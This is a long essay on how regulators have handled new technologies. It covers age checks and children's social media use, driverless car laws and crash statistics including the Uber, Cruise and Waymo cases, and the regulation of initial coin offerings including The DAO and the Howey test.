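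Kagan has the stronger argument about precedent. A website owner who checked credit cards under the Child Online Protection Act was safe from prosecution, much as a Texas site that checks IDs is safe from fines, so there is little difference between requiring age checks and making them a defense. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* makes a related criticism, that the Court now applies different tests to burdens and bans. The majority had a stronger case on the facts. The Court had recommended filters in 2004, parents had had two decades to install them, and children were still seeing pornography.

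The ruling barely addresses whether age checks work. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared states that passed age-check laws with similar states that hadn't. Searches for the largest pornography site that complied fell by about half, and searches for the largest one that ignored the laws rose by about half. The ruling also doesn't obviously extend to social media. The Congressional Research Service notes that obscenity is the only kind of speech for which the Court has let legislatures set different limits for children and adults. In 2011 the Court refused to do the same for violent video games.

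### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has no American equivalent. Since 25 July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to keep them from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services that allow such material must use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom reported later that year that visits to pornography sites had fallen by about a third. Daily use of VPNs, tools that can make a user appear to be in another country, roughly doubled and then fell partway back. Neither figure shows how much of the drop in visits came from children.

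Australia went further and, since 10 December 2025, has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The regulator's evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect until about three months after.

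| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agrees that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The number of account holders fell by about a fifth, but most of those who no longer had accounts seem to have kept watching, since anyone can use YouTube without logging in. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had never asked their age. So the three months of data are better evidence about enforcement than about whether keeping children off social media would benefit them. The study also has no comparison group, and children of this age tend to use social media more as they get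 older, which could hide some of the law's effect.

Other researchers found much the same. Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds* describes a *BMJ* analysis of 408 adolescents in New South Wales, in which more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Teenagers who quit alone lose touch with friends, so quitting is attractive only if enough others quit too. A summary with the same title from BFI (2026), an economics institute at the University of Chicago, puts the tipping point at about two-thirds of a teenager's peers. It also reports that in the researchers' survey of 746 teenagers, only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied with the ban.

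By August the regulator had not taken any platform to court. MLex (2026) reports that the regulator doubted it could win, because it can't compel companies to hand over the documents that would prove a violation. The government has responded with a bill that would double the fines and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In early November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges to the ban, one from a rights group and one from the forum site Reddit (McGuirk 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

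The US House passed its own child-safety package in June, and a Senate committee has since advanced four rival proposals. The House version says it doesn't require age verification, but Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt that the legal risk will push companies to check everyone's age.

### Does social media harm children?

Australia's law assumes that it does. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites a government-commissioned survey in which 96 percent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70 percent of those users had seen harmful content, and about 14 percent had experienced grooming. Legislators in 1995 had no comparable data. But the survey measured exposure, and the argument is mostly about how exposure affects mental health.

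The best-known case for harm is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety after about 2012, especially among girls. Skeptics reply that the correlations are tiny and that unhappy teenagers may go online more. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

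Studies that follow the same children over time have produced different results. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later. Symptoms didn't predict later use. Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms.

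In the largest experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 American adults to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and others for one. Staying off for six weeks improved an index of mood by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which fits Haidt's account, but the study included no children.

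Haidt argues that the measured effects are small because they come from individuals who quit while their friends stayed. The tipping-point research in Australia makes this plausible. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) comes closer to testing it by studying Facebook's spread across American colleges, one campus at a time, between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect in the deactivation experiment but still small, and it concerns college students on a site that had no algorithmic feed for most of that period.

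Small averages don't rule out serious harm to a minority. If social media made one child in fifty worse by one standard deviation and left the others alone, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most of these studies to detect reliably. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that risk depends more on a child's vulnerability and on harmful content than on hours of use. If they are right, an age limit on accounts is poorly targeted, because it applies to every child below the limit regardless of vulnerability or the content they see. The evidence supports duties aimed at particular content and designs better than it supports a general ban, but it is too weak to show that a well-enforced ban would fail.

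### The fear of 1995, thirty years on

The evidence is much clearer on the two things that frightened parents in 1995, online pornography and the luring of children. For *Teens and Pornography*, Robb and Mann (2023) surveyed about 1,350 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nearly three-quarters had seen pornography online, typically first at about age 12, and more than half had come across it by accident. In 1997 Stevens could fairly write that this seldom happened. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose head knew of ten or twelve prominent luring cases in 1995, received more than 546,000 reports of online enticement in 2024. A report isn't a confirmed crime, and a new law that year required companies to file more of them, but reporting rules can't account for all of that growth.

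People who called the alarm of 1995 a panic were right about Rimm's number, but they were wrong about the danger. Children's access to pornography remained a risk after the awkward software that had limited it was gone. The danger also changed form. A curious teenager once had to decode files, whereas strangers and videos now reach children through apps.

Exon's law was still far too broad. Even the majority in *Paxton*, which upheld age checks, distinguished *Reno* and left it standing. Congress overreacted in the 1996 Act by trying to punish individual speakers for what children might see. The same Act also gave immunity to the companies that would later choose what children see, and this became the beginnings of an underreaction once the courts widened the immunity. Members of Congress are still trying to take it back.

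## 2011 to 2026: driverless cars, from missed forecasts to measured crash rates

The first laws on driverless cars responded to a promise, rather than to a warning as the laws on online pornography had. The promise was that cars would soon drive themselves and prevent most of the crashes that kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

### The forecasts of 2016

In January 2016 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, wrote on Twitter that in about two years "summon should work anywhere connected by land", so an owner in Los Angeles could call a car from New York. That August Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, announced that the company would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals in ride services in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and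 that "by 2025, private car ownership will all-but end in major U.S. cities".

In 2021 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, ran the only driverless taxi service open to the American public, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Lyft sold its self-driving division that year, and Ford closed its own in 2022.

All three men had something to sell. By the end of 2016 Tesla was charging $3,000 for a "full self-driving" option that didn't exist yet. But having a commercial interest didn't always make people optimistic. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that the industry was "not even close" to a car that could drive itself anywhere. Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had worked on automated driving for decades, guessed in 2016 that such a car might not arrive until 2075.

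Much of the confusion came from using one word for different machines. SAE International, an engineering body, grades automation from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 4 car needs nobody watching, but only works in a limited area or in certain conditions. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. Ford was promising Level 4 and Musk was describing something close to Level 5, while the Autopilot system Tesla was selling was Level 2. A legislator could have asked which level a forecast was about, and whether anyone had run such a car without a person ready to take over.

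### Rules for cars that had not arrived

In June 2011, five years before these forecasts, Nevada became the first state to pass a law on autonomous vehicles, after lobbying by Google. The law directed the state's motor vehicle department to write rules, which required companies to log 10,000 miles of testing elsewhere, post a bond and keep two people in each test car. The department licensed a Google Toyota Prius in May 2012. A driverless taxi service took much longer. Amazon's Zoox opened one to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, a launch that eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* mentions.

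Nevada's law came too early, but it did little damage because it restricted almost nobody and was easy to amend. Another Nevada law from the same year was a worse mistake. It banned drivers from using handheld phones but exempted anyone in a car that was legally driving itself, on the assumption that these cars wouldn't need a person's attention.

Unlike California, Arizona didn't require companies testing self-driving cars to get a special permit or report crashes. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order that told state agencies to support testing on public roads and set up an oversight committee. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars after the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed them and mocked California for overregulating.

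The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, published its first full policy on automated cars in September 2016. It invited companies to submit a voluntary safety assessment covering 15 topics, such as how a car detects objects and what it does when a system fails. A year later the Trump administration cut the list to 12 topics and told companies they did not have to submit their assessments.

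Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption, and the law caps each manufacturer at 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed by voice vote on 6 September 2017, would have raised the cap to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third. It would also have stopped states from regulating the design or performance of driverless cars. The Senate's version got through committee, but several Democrats blocked it because they thought it too weak on safety, and it expired at the end of 2018.

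This bill was the clearest case of preparing for cars that didn't come. For years afterwards no company came near the existing cap, so the bill's failure held up very little. One useful provision would have made the safety assessments compulsory, but the bill might also have weakened the state permit systems that later provided most of the oversight.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't write regulations, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

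The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber hadn't programmed the software to expect that. The software labeled her a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle, and kept switching between labels. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Even then it didn't brake, because Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent hard braking at false alarms and was relying on the person in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies.

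That person, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), and its self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. The car was a Volvo with built-in automatic emergency braking, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* confirms that the braking system was not active. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

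The NTSB told the Senate that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators asked whether Ducey's committee or the state's transportation and public safety departments had sought safety information from the companies. None had collected any. In the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, but in one a car hit a post in a bicycle lane, and in another the safety driver had to grab the wheel to avoid a head-on collision.

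NTSB (2019) set out these safety issues in a letter to NHTSA that December. The board wanted NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept submission voluntary. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Arizona's order looked bad by then, and its weakness had been foreseeable. The technology was new, but people who study aviation already knew the danger of having a bored person supervise a machine that nearly always works.

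### Why a few million miles prove little

A regulator can learn very little about a death rate from a few million miles of driving, whether or not somebody dies. Press accounts put Uber's total at roughly 3 million miles. Human drivers in the United States kill far fewer than one person over that distance, but the fatal crash in Tempe was not enough to show that self-driving cars were far more dangerous than people.

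The United States had 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The government estimates around 1.2 for 2024.

A company whose cars have driven 10 million miles without killing anyone has shown almost nothing about its death rate. Cars exactly as deadly as the average would be expected to cause 0.126 deaths over that distance. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^−0.126, or about 88 percent. Cars five times as deadly would still have a 53 percent chance of causing no deaths.

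A common standard is to ask for enough miles that average cars would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. This requires an expected 3.0 deaths, because e to the minus 3.0 is about 0.05:

3.0 ÷ (1.26 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 238 million miles

A company whose cars have driven 238 million miles without a death can say with 95 percent confidence that they are less deadly than average. With one death it needs about 377 million miles, and with two, about 500 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in 2016 with the lower death rate of the time, and got 275 million miles for the case with no deaths. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, which would occur over about 7.6 billion miles at the average rate.

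The same arithmetic applies to Uber. An average driver would have about a 4 percent chance of killing someone in 3 million miles, so the crash was evidence against the company. But the 95 percent confidence interval for one death in 3 million miles runs from about 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes both the human average and a rate about 150 times higher. Arizona couldn't have calculated a useful death rate before or after the crash, but it could have asked about the 37 earlier incidents and whether Uber had a safety plan.

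### Counting crashes without counting miles

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes in which a driverless system or Level 2 driver assistance had been running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag, within a day of learning about them, and minor crashes of driverless cars every month.

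This order was the first federal rule in this history to address cars already on the road, and so far it has held up best. Its main defect is that it collects crash counts but not miles driven. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes Tesla's share to the size of its fleet rather than a higher risk per mile. That may be right, but checking it would require mileage data that the order doesn't collect. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learn about a crash only if a customer complains.

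Attempts to supply the missing miles can produce misleading rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, not far from the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the miles are all from California, while the incidents are from several jurisdictions. Some of the incidents are also near misses or software faults that no human driver would report to the police. Like Grassley's 83.5 percent, the figure compares unlike things, though this paper acknowledges the mismatch in jurisdictions.

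The order also produces a lot of trivial reports. Waymo estimates on its safety page that 41 percent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Since NHTSA revised the order in 2025, companies have had five days to report a serious crash, and they can leave out minor driverless crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only serious consequence is towing. The damage threshold is sensible, but the towing change is harder to defend because driver assistance is the technology the government knows least about.

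### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour, although the city's fire department objected that the cars got in the way of its crews.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in downtown San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran into her. The software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

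Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned about it from another agency and got the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it, and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

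On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise recalled its 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise might well have survived the second if it had been candid about it. California could act within weeks because Cruise needed a permit that the state could take away. Arizona had no such permit to take from Uber. But the case also exposed a weakness in any reporting duty, since the regulator depends on the company to describe its own worst incidents.

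### Waymo's measured record

Waymo has now driven far enough for useful comparisons, at least for injuries. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's reported crashes with police-reported crashes per mile in the areas where Waymo operates. According to eWeek, Waymo had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

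The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its safety page reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The estimates have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an early study over 7.1 million miles found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes.

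Waymo produced these figures and chose the benchmark, so its choices matter. One was to correct for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. Another objection is that Waymo's new cars are being compared with older ones. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addressed this by comparing Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent cars that have modern safety features. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, almost the same reductions as in the comparison with all cars.

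The best independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reported that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. For the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, the researchers had to classify crashes by reading the companies' descriptions, a method they called unsustainable. They judged only 22 percent of 736 crashes serious enough to count, according to Carrier Management (2026). They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

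IIHS's estimates also varied a lot between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims on its own page that its cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crashes, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the streets where its cars drive most. I expect the true advantage to be large, but the figures are so far apart that a regulator shouldn't quote either alone.

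Waymo's death rate is still uncertain, because human drivers at the national average would have caused only 3.4 deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. At least one person has died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. If that death counts, Waymo needs about 377 million miles to pass the test above. The national average is also generous to Waymo, since it includes rural roads and freeways, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need nearly 40 years to reach 7.6 billion.

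Quartz (2026) adds that the data come from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, where the company has had the most trouble this year.

### Recalls and open investigations

Waymo cars of the same generation run essentially the same software, so a mistake by one is usually a mistake any of them could make. The company has issued five recalls since December 2025, each covering thousands of vehicles.

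| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down, then drove into standing water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Didn't stay stopped for police hand signals |

The school-bus problem shows how a regulator can use a mileage figure. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it had engaged with Waymo over a single incident. Because Waymo had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, the agency reasoned that there had probably been others. In December, Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 incidents since the start of the school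 year.

Waymo said it had updated every car by 17 November 2025, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the update worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The NTSB is investigating too. Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. However, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company refused requests to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pickup times. In at least one case, a remote worker in Michigan contributed to the error by misidentifying a bus.

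Waymo had already recalled its cars once over freeway driving and paused its freeway service. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall for standing water in May and sent its letter on the construction zones in June. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. In early November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then stopped freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The recall documents list eleven entries into closed lanes in about six weeks, without a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

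The DMV cited repeated entries into work zones that earlier fixes hadn't stopped. Waymo could fairly point out that nobody was hurt and that its overall record is excellent, but entering an empty work zone and entering one full of people look the same in a crash count until somebody gets hurt. Footage of the car and the officers went viral, and Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, had warned in July against overreacting to "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive reported. But the order left the rest of Waymo's service alone, which makes it a much narrower response than Ducey's or the one Cruise faced.

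### The law in 2026

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve driverless cars before they go on the road, but it can order a recall if it finds a defect. In July 2026, nine years after the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, the Trump administration was still working on requirements for how such cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that San Francisco's leaders support it.

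States have filled the gap. In California, a company needs one permit from the DMV, which judges safety, and another from the CPUC to carry paying passengers. It must also get the DMV's approval before expanding to a new area (CPUC, 2026). According to Sierra Daily News, the state's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and they set standards for remote workers. Other states are now writing rules for driverless trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular service.

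Britain passed a comprehensive law, the Automated Vehicles Act, in May 2024. The government will authorize a vehicle only if it drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company, rather than the person in the car, then answers for how it drives. The act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the government, the kind of conduct that brought down Cruise. The government planned small taxi-style pilots from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027. Parliament could learn from Tempe and Cruise, but it wrote the act when few such cars were on British roads, so the standard hasn't yet been applied to a vehicle that crashes less than people do but keeps driving into work zones.

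### The risk already on the road

While legislators were preparing for driverless cars, millions of people were buying cars that still needed a driver. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing the highway. The NTSB concluded in September 2017 that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that checking for a hand on the wheel was a poor way to tell whether the driver was paying attention. In the same week the Trump administration published its shorter list of safety topics, which covered only Levels 3 to 5, whereas the 2016 version had applied much of its advice to Level 2 as well.

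NHTSA investigated Brown's crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It said that crash rates in Teslas had fallen by almost 40 percent after the company added automatic steering. A small consulting firm, Quality Control Systems, sued to get the data and published its own analysis in 2019. Most of the 43,781 cars had incomplete mileage records, and among the 5,714 with complete ones, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent. NHTSA's figure was therefore unreliable, although the increase doesn't prove that automatic steering caused crashes, because the 5,714 cars may not have been typical.

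NHTSA opened another investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings to drivers. The agency's analysis, finished in April 2024, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to have played a part. The agency immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, much as it later did over Waymo cars and school buses.

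The crashes that killed Brown and Herzberg both involved a person who was supposed to be watching a system that had given them little reason to. That danger was visible by mid-2016, and it affected far more cars than any driverless fleet. None of the SELF DRIVE Act, Nevada's law or Arizona's order addressed it. Britain's act partly addresses it by restricting which vehicles companies may market as self-driving. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that the company's more advanced system, still Level 2 but sold as "Full Self-Driving", had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

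## 2016 to 2026: coin offerings, two national bans and their reversal

Regulators had years to think about driverless cars before many people rode in one, but coin offerings rose and fell much faster. An initial coin offering, or ICO, is a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public, usually by a start-up that hasn't built its product yet. In *Ban, Boom, and Echo! Entrepreneurship and Initial Coin Offerings*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker found only four from before mid-2015. Offerings raised about $7 billion in 2017 and $19.7 billion in 2018, but only $4.1 billion in the first ten months of 2019. China and South Korea banned them in September 2017, before the peak. In November 2026, South Korea's government proposed to allow them again.

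### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund with no managers. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that thousands of computers keep identical copies of. Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and can store programs that hold ether and pay it out according to their code.

Members of a German start-up called Slock.it wrote the fund's program, published a paper explaining it and promoted it on a website. For about a month in spring 2016, anyone could send ether to the program and receive DAO tokens in return. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and would share the profits. They could also sell their tokens on trading websites. The law firm WilmerHale notes that the organizers didn't limit the number of buyers or ask whether they understood investing. When the sale closed, the program had issued 1.15 billion tokens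 for about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, or about 13 cents a token.

The DAO's website told buyers that a leading security company had reviewed the code and that "no stone was left unturned during those five whole days of security analysis". The reviewers had missed a flaw in the code that let holders leave. A departing holder could "split" from the fund and take out a share of the ether, but the program sent the ether before it reduced the holder's balance. In June 2016 someone wrote a second program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. The DAO's records still showed the holder's full balance, so it paid repeatedly until about a third of the fund was gone.

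The DAO never funded a project, but its token holders got their money back. The thief couldn't spend the ether at once because a split took about 46 days. In July most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the software that moved the ether to a place where token holders could reclaim it.

Buyers in this episode had paid for a promise they couldn't check and put their money in a common pool that a thief could empty. Regulators concentrated on the first danger.

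### An orange grove in Florida

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. A company that sells securities to the public must register the sale and disclose its finances, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The law's definition of a security includes an "investment contract", a term Congress did not define.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, along with a contract under which an affiliated company would tend the trees, sell the fruit and send the buyers their share of the proceeds. Many of the buyers were hotel guests from out of state who did not intend to farm. The Court held that the company was selling investment contracts, whatever it called them. Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment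 contract if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

The SEC (2017) applied the test to The DAO in a report published on 25 July 2017. Three parts were easy to meet because ether counted as money, the buyers had pooled it, and the fund's sole purpose was to earn a return. The fourth was harder to establish because The DAO claimed to have no managers and the token holders could vote. The SEC answered that buyers relied on Slock.it's founders and on "curators", people the founders had chosen to screen projects before a vote. Holders had limited votes and little information to base them on, so in practice the profits depended on other people's work.

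The SEC brought no charges, and it didn't call every token a security. According to WilmerHale, a token that people bought to use a product, and that wasn't marketed for its investment potential, would probably fail the "expectation of profits" part of the test. The SEC also found that the websites trading DAO tokens met the legal definition of an exchange and seemed to have no exemption from registering. Few people paid much attention to that finding at the time, but it became important five years later.

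Applying an old law had advantages over writing a new one. The SEC didn't need to predict how the technology would develop, because the test depends on what the seller promises, not on the technology used. Buyers in an illegal offering could also demand their money back with interest. The messaging company Telegram had raised $1.7 billion for a token by 2018. After the SEC sued, Telegram agreed in 2020 to return more than $1.2 billion of that money.

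But a test that depends on the facts of each sale is slow and hard to predict. In 2023, about a decade after Ripple's XRP token went on sale, a federal judge ruled that the payments company had broken the law by selling XRP to institutions, but not by selling it on exchanges to buyers who couldn't tell who the seller was.

### Two bans in one month

China's ban came first. On 4 September 2017 the People's Bank of China (the central bank) and six other agencies ordered an immediate halt to all offerings and told organizers who had already raised money to return it. Caixin Global's *China Claws Back at Cryptocurrencies With Ban on Initial Coin Offerings* reports that a committee had sent provincial governments a list of 60 platforms to inspect, and that the two largest had already stopped voluntarily. In the first half of 2017, 105,000 Chinese investors put 2.6 billion yuan (about $396 million)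 into 65 offerings, an average of about $3,800 each, which was a lot of money for ordinary Chinese savers at the time.

Officials had recently left online peer-to-peer lending alone for too long. It grew for years, and one of the largest lenders, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that had taken money from about 900,000 people. Officials dealt with coin offerings in less than a year.

South Korea followed on 29 September. Its Financial Services Commission banned "all forms of initial coin offerings", according to Quartz, whatever technology or name the seller used. CoinDesk's *South Korean Regulator Issues ICO Ban* reports that the regulator cited recent arrests of people who had sold fake cryptocurrencies to about 1,000 investors for 25 billion won ($22 million). The arrests are weak support for a ban, because they show the police could already pursue such fraud under existing law. Parliament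 never turned the ban into a statute, so it rested on the regulator's announcement and on companies' reluctance to challenge it.

### Switzerland and Malta

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, by contrast, acted against the same kind of fraud but left other offerings alone. In September 2017 it shut down the companies behind a fake cryptocurrency called E-Coin, which had taken at least 4 million francs from several hundred people.

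In February 2018 FINMA published guidelines that sorted tokens by what they did. Payment tokens worked like money and came under anti-money-laundering rules. Utility tokens gave access to a service, and FINMA didn't treat them as securities if buyers could already use them. Asset tokens promised a share of profits or repayment of a debt, and FINMA regulated them as securities. A company could describe its plan to FINMA and get an answer before selling anything. FINMA's approach was close in substance to the SEC's, but a Swiss issuer could find out much sooner which rules applied to it.

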